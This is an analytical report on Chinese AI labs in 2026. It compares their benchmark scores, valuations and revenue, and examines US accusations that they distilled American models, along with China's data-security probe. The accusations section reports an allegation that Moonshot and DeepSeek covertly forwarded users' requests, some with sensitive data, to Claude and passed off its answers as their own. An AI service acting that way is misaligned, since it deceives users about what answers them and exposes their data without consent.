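DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 40 in September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). An update released on 17 October, and apparently named V4.1 Flash 1017 after that date, scored 45. K3 was then at 44 and GPT-6 Astra at 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3*.

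Moonshot overtook both Chinese rivals on 23 October with K3.1 Pro. Kimi's release post describes the model as K3 with much more post-training. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that its score of 55 put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot offered the model through its API from the first day and released the weights on 4 November.

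### User votes and longer-term measures

Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, put K3 higher than Artificial Analysis did. Its visitors give a task to two unnamed models and choose the result they prefer. K3 entered Arena's coding ranking in first place, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). K3 cannot have won on reputation because the models are unnamed, but voters may choose a web page without ever finding the errors in its code.

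The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long as four months.

Artificial Analysis introduced a similar long-term scale, the Progress Index, with version 5. On that scale, K3.1 Pro reached a level first associated with a proprietary American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A delay of about three months shows Moonshot's position better than a gap in points, which can quadruple when the tests change.

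### The four companies' models in October

DeepSeek's best model in October was V4.1 Flash 1017. GPT-6 Astra is included for comparison. Costs per task also depend on the version, and are from version 4.3.2 unless marked otherwise. K3's cost per task rose from $0.94 to $2.00 between July and October, though its token prices did not change.

| Model | Earlier score | v4.3.2, October | v5, 27 October | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per task |
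|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | – | 55 | 46 | $2.00 / $10.00 | $2.11 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 57 (v4.1, July) | 44 | 28 to 32, estimated | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2.00 |
| V4.1 Flash 1017 (DeepSeek) | – | 45 | 32 | $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 60 (v4.1.1, August) | – | 32 | $1.40 / $4.40 | $0.68 (v4.1.1) |
| M3 (MiniMax) | 44 (v4.1, June) | – | At most 32 | – | – |
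| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 53 | 57 | – | $3.26 |

Artificial Analysis has not given K3 a version 5 score at the model's highest setting. The estimate of that score uses K3's results on seven of the nine tests and a range of plausible values for the other two. MiniMax's upper limit is 32 because no model with downloadable weights scored higher than DeepSeek's and Zhipu's.

The prices in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* match DeepSeek's peak-hour prices for V4.1 Flash. Franzen (2026) reports in VentureBeat that DeepSeek charged half as much at other times. Even at the peak-hour price, V4.1 Flash scored one point higher than K3 at about an eighth of the cost.

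K3.1 Pro's token prices are a third lower than K3's, but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives a slightly higher cost per task for the newer model. K3.1 Pro produced less output than K3 over the whole index, so it probably reads more input on each task. Its prices no longer undercut those of every strong American model. GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same per token and scored 55 on version 5, nine points more than K3.1 Pro.

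### Valuation and score side by side

Comparing the companies in both June and October is more informative than looking at October alone. The June scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) and the October scores from version 5, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Company | Score in June | Value around June | Score on 27 October | Value around October |
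|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 51 (GLM-5.2) | $128 billion, 22 June | 32 (GLM-5.3) | $66 billion in early September, $26 billion on 13 November |
| DeepSeek | 44 (V4 Pro) | $52 billion, mid-June | 32 (V4.1 Flash 1017) | $90 billion, round reported complete on 22 October |
| MiniMax | 44 (M3) | $34 billion, end of May | At most 32 (M3) | $7.4 billion, 22 October |
| Moonshot | 43 (K2.6) | $20 billion, round closing in June | 46 (K3.1 Pro) | $50 billion, reported on 6 October |

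MiniMax's October value is an estimate from the day its stock fell below the offer price of HK$165.

In June, Zhipu ranked first and Moonshot last on both valuation and benchmark score, with DeepSeek and MiniMax in between, tied on score. But this agreement between the rankings depends on the dates used. MiniMax's $34 billion valuation dates from the day before it released M3, and by 8 July the company was worth only about $15 billion, less than Moonshot.

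In October the companies no longer ranked in the same order by valuation as by benchmark score. Moonshot had the highest-scoring model but a much lower valuation than DeepSeek. Zhipu had the same score as DeepSeek, and its market value fell below Moonshot's $50 billion between early September and mid-November. Only MiniMax ranked roughly the same on both measures, at the bottom.

The timing of the deals explains part of the mismatch. Moonshot and DeepSeek both settled on their asking prices in July, before the October models came out. At that point K3 had 57 points, and DeepSeek's best model in the June ranking had 44. But these earlier scores make DeepSeek's price harder to explain, because the company was asking for about 40% more than Moonshot with a model that had scored 13 points lower.

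Four companies are too few to establish a positive or negative relation between valuation and benchmark score. Four companies can be ranked by value in 24 ways. With two tied on score, two of those rankings would match the scores perfectly, so a match like June's would occur by chance one time in twelve. With four companies, a correlation has to be above 0.95 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

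The valuations also measure different things. Two are prices that investors negotiated privately, and two come from stock markets where very few shares could trade for part of the year. There are more plausible explanations for the differences than there are companies, so nobody can separate the explanations statistically, only check each one against particular cases.

### What else could explain the prices

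A lead on the index probably does not last long enough to support a valuation by itself. Among the four companies, first place passed from Zhipu in June to Moonshot in July, probably back to Zhipu in August, and to Moonshot again in October. An investor who cares about profits in 2031 has little reason to pay for a lead of a few weeks. This fits the fall in Zhipu's value, which in early September was half its June peak even though GLM-5.3 had just passed K3. It does not explain why DeepSeek was worth more than the others.

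If customers switch easily, a high score should be more valuable for a while, because sales would move quickly to the best model. K3's sales did rise quickly, but by July DeepSeek's ARR had also grown very quickly without a leading model. Its V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task that month, less than a twentieth of K3's cost. In the summer, 华尔街见闻's *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105* put the smaller V4 Flash at about $0.03 per task and K3 at $0.86. Many customers seem to want the lowest-priced model that is good enough, and the index does not rank models that way.

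Revenue fits the valuations better than scores do:

| Company | Value around October | Latest revenue rate | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $90 billion | $1 billion ARR in September (Sacra's estimate) | 82.9% on API sales, unaudited |
| Moonshot | $50 billion | Above $1 billion ARR in August | Not published |
| Zhipu | $26 billion to $66 billion | $284 million a year, first half | 24.6% on API sales |
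| MiniMax | $7.4 billion | Above $300 million ARR in May | 18% overall |

The two companies with about $1 billion of annualised sales had the highest agreed valuations. But in early September the market valued Zhipu at more than four times as much as MiniMax, although the two had similar revenue in the first half of the year. Zhipu's better model may partly explain the difference.

Lower costs of serving customers could explain why DeepSeek is valued more highly than Moonshot. At the reported margin, $1 billion of sales would leave DeepSeek with about $829 million after computing costs, and investors valued the company at about 109 times that amount. Moonshot would need a gross margin of 46% for its $50 billion valuation to represent the same multiple of gross profit. If its margin is closer to Zhipu's, its investors paid far more for each dollar of gross profit than DeepSeek's did.

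DeepSeek's margin is plausible given its model's size. V4.1 Flash 1017 uses 16 billion parameters for each token, and K3 uses 104 billion, 6.5 times as many. K3.1 Pro, which is built on K3, costs 6.7 times as much as V4.1 Flash 1017 per input token and 8.3 times as much per output token. DeepSeek's low prices may therefore come mostly from a smaller model, though the cost of a token also depends on the chips and how heavily they are used.

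Liang Wenfeng's reputation is impossible to measure. Most of DeepSeek's June investors accepted his strict terms when its best model was seven points behind Zhipu's, which suggests they trusted him a lot. But DeepSeek also had more willing investors than it needed, so the terms don't show how much of the price was due to Liang.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund and China Mobile invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot, so state backing does not explain the difference between their valuations. It may have raised both valuations by making investors more confident of regulatory approval.

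Scarcity of shares explains the swings in the listed companies' market values better than any benchmark result. Zhipu lost 80% of its market value between 22 June and 13 November, as more of its shares became tradable, even though it meanwhile released a model that probably overtook K3.

### The case that benchmarks drive prices

Moonshot's history is the best evidence that model quality affects valuation. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in the spring, when K2.6 was its best model, and at $31.5 billion before new money in the next round. K3 came third on the index on 17 July, and Moonshot's plan to seek a $50 billion valuation was public by 22 July. Moonshot's ARR in August was more than three times its June level, and by early October investors had put in money at the $50 billion valuation.

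K3 also surprised analysts, who had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). The surprise matters for the valuation because investors should already have priced in the progress they expected.

MiniMax is a rough comparison for Moonshot because the two had similar sales and valuations in early summer. MiniMax released M3, which scored 44, and Moonshot released K3, which scored 57 on the same version of the index. By early September MiniMax was worth about $15 billion, while Moonshot was completing a round at $50 billion. MiniMax's lock-up expiry complicates the comparison, but its stock had already lost more than half its value before the lock-up expired.

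Daily share prices show the same pattern. Zhipu's stock jumped after the release of GLM-5.2, which scored 11 points higher than its predecessor, while MiniMax's fell on the day it released M3. Both stocks dropped when Moonshot presented K3.1 Pro. These reactions are hard to interpret, however, because Zhipu's jump coincided with good news about its Shanghai listing, and its later gain after GLM-5.4 disappeared within hours.

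Moonshot's benchmark score, sales and price all rose together, which makes it hard to tell whether the score raised the price. Moonshot set its asking price five days after launching K3, but that does not prove the ranking changed investors' minds, because the company knew how good K3 was before anyone else did and could choose when to ask for money. The price stayed at $50 billion when GLM-5.3 apparently overtook K3, probably because Moonshot had already made its offer. Investors may have cared about the ranking only because it suggested K3 would sell well.

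The four companies' records suggest that benchmark results change a company's price around a release, but that revenue, margins and the supply of shares explain more of the difference between companies. If so, K3.1 Pro's October score will matter little to buyers of Moonshot's shares in early 2027. The model will be at least two months old when Moonshot sets its offer price, and competitors have since released newer ones: Zhipu's GLM-5.4 in November and MiniMax's M4 in December.

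## Accusations of copying US models, and government investigations

Kimi K3.1 Pro led its Chinese rivals in October, but part of its performance may have come from American models. Anthropic and the US government accuse Moonshot of training its models on the outputs of US models without permission. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot passed customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. That allegation led China's internet regulator to question Moonshot's staff. The regulator's investigation is more likely to delay the listing than anything the US government is known to have done.

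### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a developer wants its model to fix software bugs. It can have the model attempt each fix many times and reward the attempts that work, but a weak model may fail a hard one a hundred times in a row and learn very little. If a stronger model writes a correct solution, the developer can train the weaker model on it and skip most of the failed attempts. The teacher can also grade the student's answers.

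Distillation is ordinary practice when the model's owner consents. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Meta highlighted its use of distillation when it released an open-weight model in August, according to Caixin Global.

US developers object when a competitor breaks their terms by training a model on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. A rival that distills Claude avoids some research costs and can then undercut Anthropic's prices. Anthropic also argues that distilled models don't inherit the original model's safeguards, and that distillation makes US chip export controls look less effective than they are. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these arguments, and it supported export controls before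 making them.

It is less clear that distillation breaks any law. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin that neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, and that US companies had therefore lobbied their government instead of suing.

### The accusations, February to October 2026

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, mostly on coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. Anthropic said data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records.

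The US government took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House official who later made the claim about Moonshot's chips in Thailand. He said campaigns to copy US models let foreign developers appear to match them at a fraction of the cost. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a diplomatic cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

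Kratsios made the first specific claim about K3 on 22 July, within a week of its launch. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform to do this, but he did not publish the information he cited.

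On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, CyberScoop reported. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies said Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3 and from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train K2. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they offered no direct evidence that the state directed them.

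Two days later Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the February accusations to seven companies. The numbers had grown a lot:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
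| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | – | No figure |

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as their own. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus models, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

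The forwarded requests contained sensitive Chinese data. Anthropic believes one user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. That user had asked Kimi to analyse footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. An engineer working for a large state-owned company had exposed internal code and valid login details from several Chinese companies.

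The requests were probably a very small part of Moonshot's business. A long coding request to K3 costs about 9 cents with caching, so 300,000 of them would bring in $27,000. Even if all 23 million exchanges had been paid requests of that size, Moonshot would have earned about $2 million from them, or roughly 3% of what it took in from May to July. The allegation therefore gives little reason to doubt Moonshot's reported ARR. It could do more damage to the trust of companies that send Moonshot their code and documents.

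The most recent accusation concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 28 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* cited people with direct knowledge who said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on the model's outputs. *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle, reported that K3.1 Pro and V4.1 Flash 1017 had benefited.

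### How much of K3 distillation could explain

Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to know that somebody extracted these exchanges, but it has to infer who did it. It says other companies saw the same activity in some of the February cases, though outsiders have no records to check.

The agencies that issued the 8 September advisory probably relied at least partly on what US developers told them, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears. They wrote that MiniMax had redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, a detail Anthropic had published in February.

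Anthropic's account also gives little support to the government's main claim about K3, that Moonshot trained it on Fable 5. Anthropic describes campaigns against its Opus models. It mentions one distillation case involving its strongest class of models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which abandoned the effort. Anthropic may have left something out, but the public evidence that K3 was trained on Fable consists of statements by US officials.

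Fable 5 came out in June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July. A developer cannot train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in a few weeks, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in post-training, the last stage, in which the developer teaches a finished base model to carry out tasks.

The volume of data fits this too. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens of useful output, Moonshot would have collected 23 billion tokens. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in a large model's main training, but it is a lot for post-training.

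Post-training can still make a large difference. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, and it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 44 for K3 on the same version. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about seven weeks before K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot had enough time to use its outputs. It is not known how many of the 11 points came from Astra and how many from Moonshot's own training.

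Other facts suggest that Moonshot did much of the work itself. K3 beat Fable 5 in Arena's tests of front-end coding, and a model trained only to imitate another rarely surpasses it. Moonshot also could not have learned from Claude's answers how to build K3's attention layers or spread its experts over many chips. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it does not estimate how good K3 would have been without those exchanges. Distillation probably improved K3 and let Moonshot finish it sooner, but it probably does not account for most of the model.

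### What China, Moonshot and other companies replied

China's commerce ministry gave the first direct government response to the claims about K3, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the accusations lacked any evidence or legal basis and threatened to take "all measures necessary" if the US harmed China's interests. It also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that Moonshot copied all of K3 from Fable, but a few weeks is long enough for post-training.

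The ministry also argued that US companies distil models too, including Chinese ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry denied the practice while defending it as normal. After the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations an attack on China's AI industry, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026).

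Moonshot did not respond to the July claims, according to *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable* (Park, 2026), and it did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions in September. Sacra, whose profile of the company covers events up to mid-November, found no public reply to Anthropic's September accusation or the Astra report. Moonshot's silence is weak evidence either way, because a company preparing a prospectus has good legal reasons to say little.

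Some large US companies oppose a broad crackdown. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with taking data without authorisation, and to deal with the latter through targeted legal and commercial rules. They were defending the technique rather than Moonshot's conduct. The signatories also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run open models, and a month later Microsoft was negotiating with Moonshot to offer K3 on its cloud.

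### What the US has adopted and threatened

The US measures known so far aim to protect American models rather than punish Moonshot. On 5 June the White House issued a national security memorandum that requires agencies to work with developers against malicious distillation. In September the security agencies urged developers to share information and to give suspected distillers less useful answers.

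Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that "we have the ability to sanction them" if foreign model developers were stealing from US companies, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. By September, members of Congress were considering penalties for Chinese companies that copy unfairly. Noqta (2026), a minor website, claims the government was also considering using the Entity List, but this needs better support. Sacra lists tighter access to US models and disputes over distillation among Moonshot's risks but mentions no sanctions in force.

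Washington could also limit which Chinese models Americans may buy. Nearly 200 US start-ups asked it not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to the Chinese commerce ministry. A general ban would conflict with the White House's position in July, when Kratsios defended open-weight models and legitimate distillation while accusing Moonshot of copying (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). That position suggests measures against particular companies, which would be worse for Moonshot than for its rivals because Kratsios named it.

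The possible measures would affect Moonshot in very different ways:

| Measure | Sales | Chips | US banks and investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Treasury sanctions | US customers and cloud companies could no longer pay Moonshot | US suppliers would have to stop dealing with it, and foreign ones might follow | Banks would have to withdraw, and US investors could neither buy nor sell |
| Treasury ban on buying its shares | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | US investors could not take part in the IPO |
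| Entity List | Little direct effect | Moonshot would need a licence for US chips and tools | No ban, but some funds might stay away |
| Limits on US purchases of Chinese models | Moonshot would lose some or all US sales | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Better defences against distillation | No immediate effect | No effect | No effect |

Full sanctions would do by far the most damage. Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, both reportedly involved in the offering, would have to leave, and Moonshot would need to find a replacement to run the share sale. Moonshot would also lose its chance of a revenue-sharing deal with Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

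Moonshot does not publish its US sales, but Sacra reports that overseas revenue overtook domestic revenue in February and that more than 70% of new users after K3's launch came from outside China. If 60% of $1 billion in ARR came from abroad, and a third of that from the United States, losing the US customers would reduce ARR by $200 million. At a valuation of 50 times ARR, that would reduce the company's value by $10 billion.

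Moonshot could more easily survive a US ban on buying its shares. The US Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, on 10 December 2021, a week before its planned Hong Kong debut. SenseTime stopped its offering, relaunched it without US investors and started trading on 30 December. Moonshot could probably do the same, but losing American funds would be a bigger problem because it hopes to raise up to $5 billion, several times what SenseTime raised.

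A company can go public while on the Entity List, as Zhipu did, though Zhipu now relies heavily on Chinese chips. Moonshot would find it harder to switch to those chips while it is short of computing power and has to run a model as large as K3. If Kratsios is right about the servers in Thailand, adding Moonshot to the Entity List could also make foreign data-centre owners less willing to rent to it.

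### The Chinese data-security investigation

The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the investigation on 22 September. Its sources said the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude. About two weeks later, in October, Kitson and others wrote that data-security investigations might affect Moonshot's IPO.

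Anthropic's September accusations set off the investigation. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CAC summoned all seven companies Anthropic had named but quickly concentrated on Moonshot and DeepSeek because of the examples Anthropic gave. The CAC did not focus on Alibaba, which had by far the most exchanges. It therefore seems to care much more about what Chinese data the companies sent abroad than about whether they copied Claude.

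Officials went to both companies' offices and interviewed managers and staff to judge how serious the leak was. They feared it had exposed military, police and business data to the United States, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's account of the story, *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026). In late September the CAC had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented. By early December there appeared to be no public outcome.

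The CAC also ran a separate, wider campaign against misuse of AI apps in 2026. It announced the campaign on 30 April, more than four months before Anthropic's September report. The campaign covered harmful content as well as data security. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu (MiniMax's Chinese name), but not Moonshot, in its headline on the first results, published on 6 July.

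### What could delay the listing or lower its price

The CSRC can consult the CAC before clearing Moonshot's listing. CSRC rules bar a company from listing overseas, including in Hong Kong, while the authorities are formally investigating it for a serious violation. The CAC can question a company's staff without opening a formal case, and the reports do not make clear whether it has opened one. If it has, Moonshot cannot list until the case ends.

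A formal case could take a long time. The CAC began reviewing the ride-hailing company Didi in July 2021 and fined it about 8 billion yuan more than a year later. A review that long would run well past the first quarter of 2027 and past early September, when Moonshot's Hong Kong application expires. The CAC could also settle the matter within weeks by ordering Moonshot to stop forwarding requests and improve its controls.

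Two developments since September suggest that a long delay is not the most likely outcome. DeepSeek, which faces the same investigation, completed its 105.5 billion yuan funding round with money from the state-owned companies China Mobile and CITIC Securities. These two investors might have known more than others about how serious the case was, although some of the funding talks began before the investigation. Moonshot also continued its restructuring and was reportedly close to finishing it in mid-November. It is quite possible that the listing will slip from the first quarter to the second or third, but a refusal looks unlikely.

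A fine would matter much less than a delay to the listing. Chinese privacy law allows fines of up to 5% of the previous year's revenue. If Moonshot's 2026 revenue is about $720 million, the maximum fine would be around $36 million, less than 0.1% of its $50 billion valuation. The Cyberspace Administration of China can also order companies to withdraw products. If it suspended Kimi in China, Moonshot would lose sales there and find it much harder to market its shares.

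The US is less likely to impose sanctions before the listing, but sanctions could delay it and lower the share price. Since July, the US government has publicly accused Moonshot of copying US models, and it could impose sanctions at any time, including the week before trading starts, as it did with SenseTime. Investors will probably want a discount for that risk even if the US imposes no sanctions.

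The distillation claims have had no visible effect on the price so far. Investors completed the $50 billion round well after Kratsios's accusation. However, the accusations may be one reason they did not offer more when Moonshot's sales jumped over the summer.

The accusations could matter more for Moonshot's future models. Anthropic has added new protections against distillation, and OpenAI has good reason to do the same after the Astra report. If K3.1 Pro depended heavily on Astra's outputs, Moonshot's next model may improve more slowly without them. Moonshot would then fall further behind the best US models, which it now trails by about three months, and its sales would probably suffer. Zhipu and DeepSeek would face the same problem, so Moonshot might not lose ground to its Chinese competitors.

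Moonshot will have to explain in its prospectus whether it forwarded customers' requests to Claude, what data left China and what the CAC has decided. Hong Kong requires companies to disclose the legal and regulatory risks that matter to investors, and the sponsors have to investigate those risks before they vouch for the prospectus. Moonshot's directors are legally responsible for these disclosures, though investors may see them only shortly before the sale.
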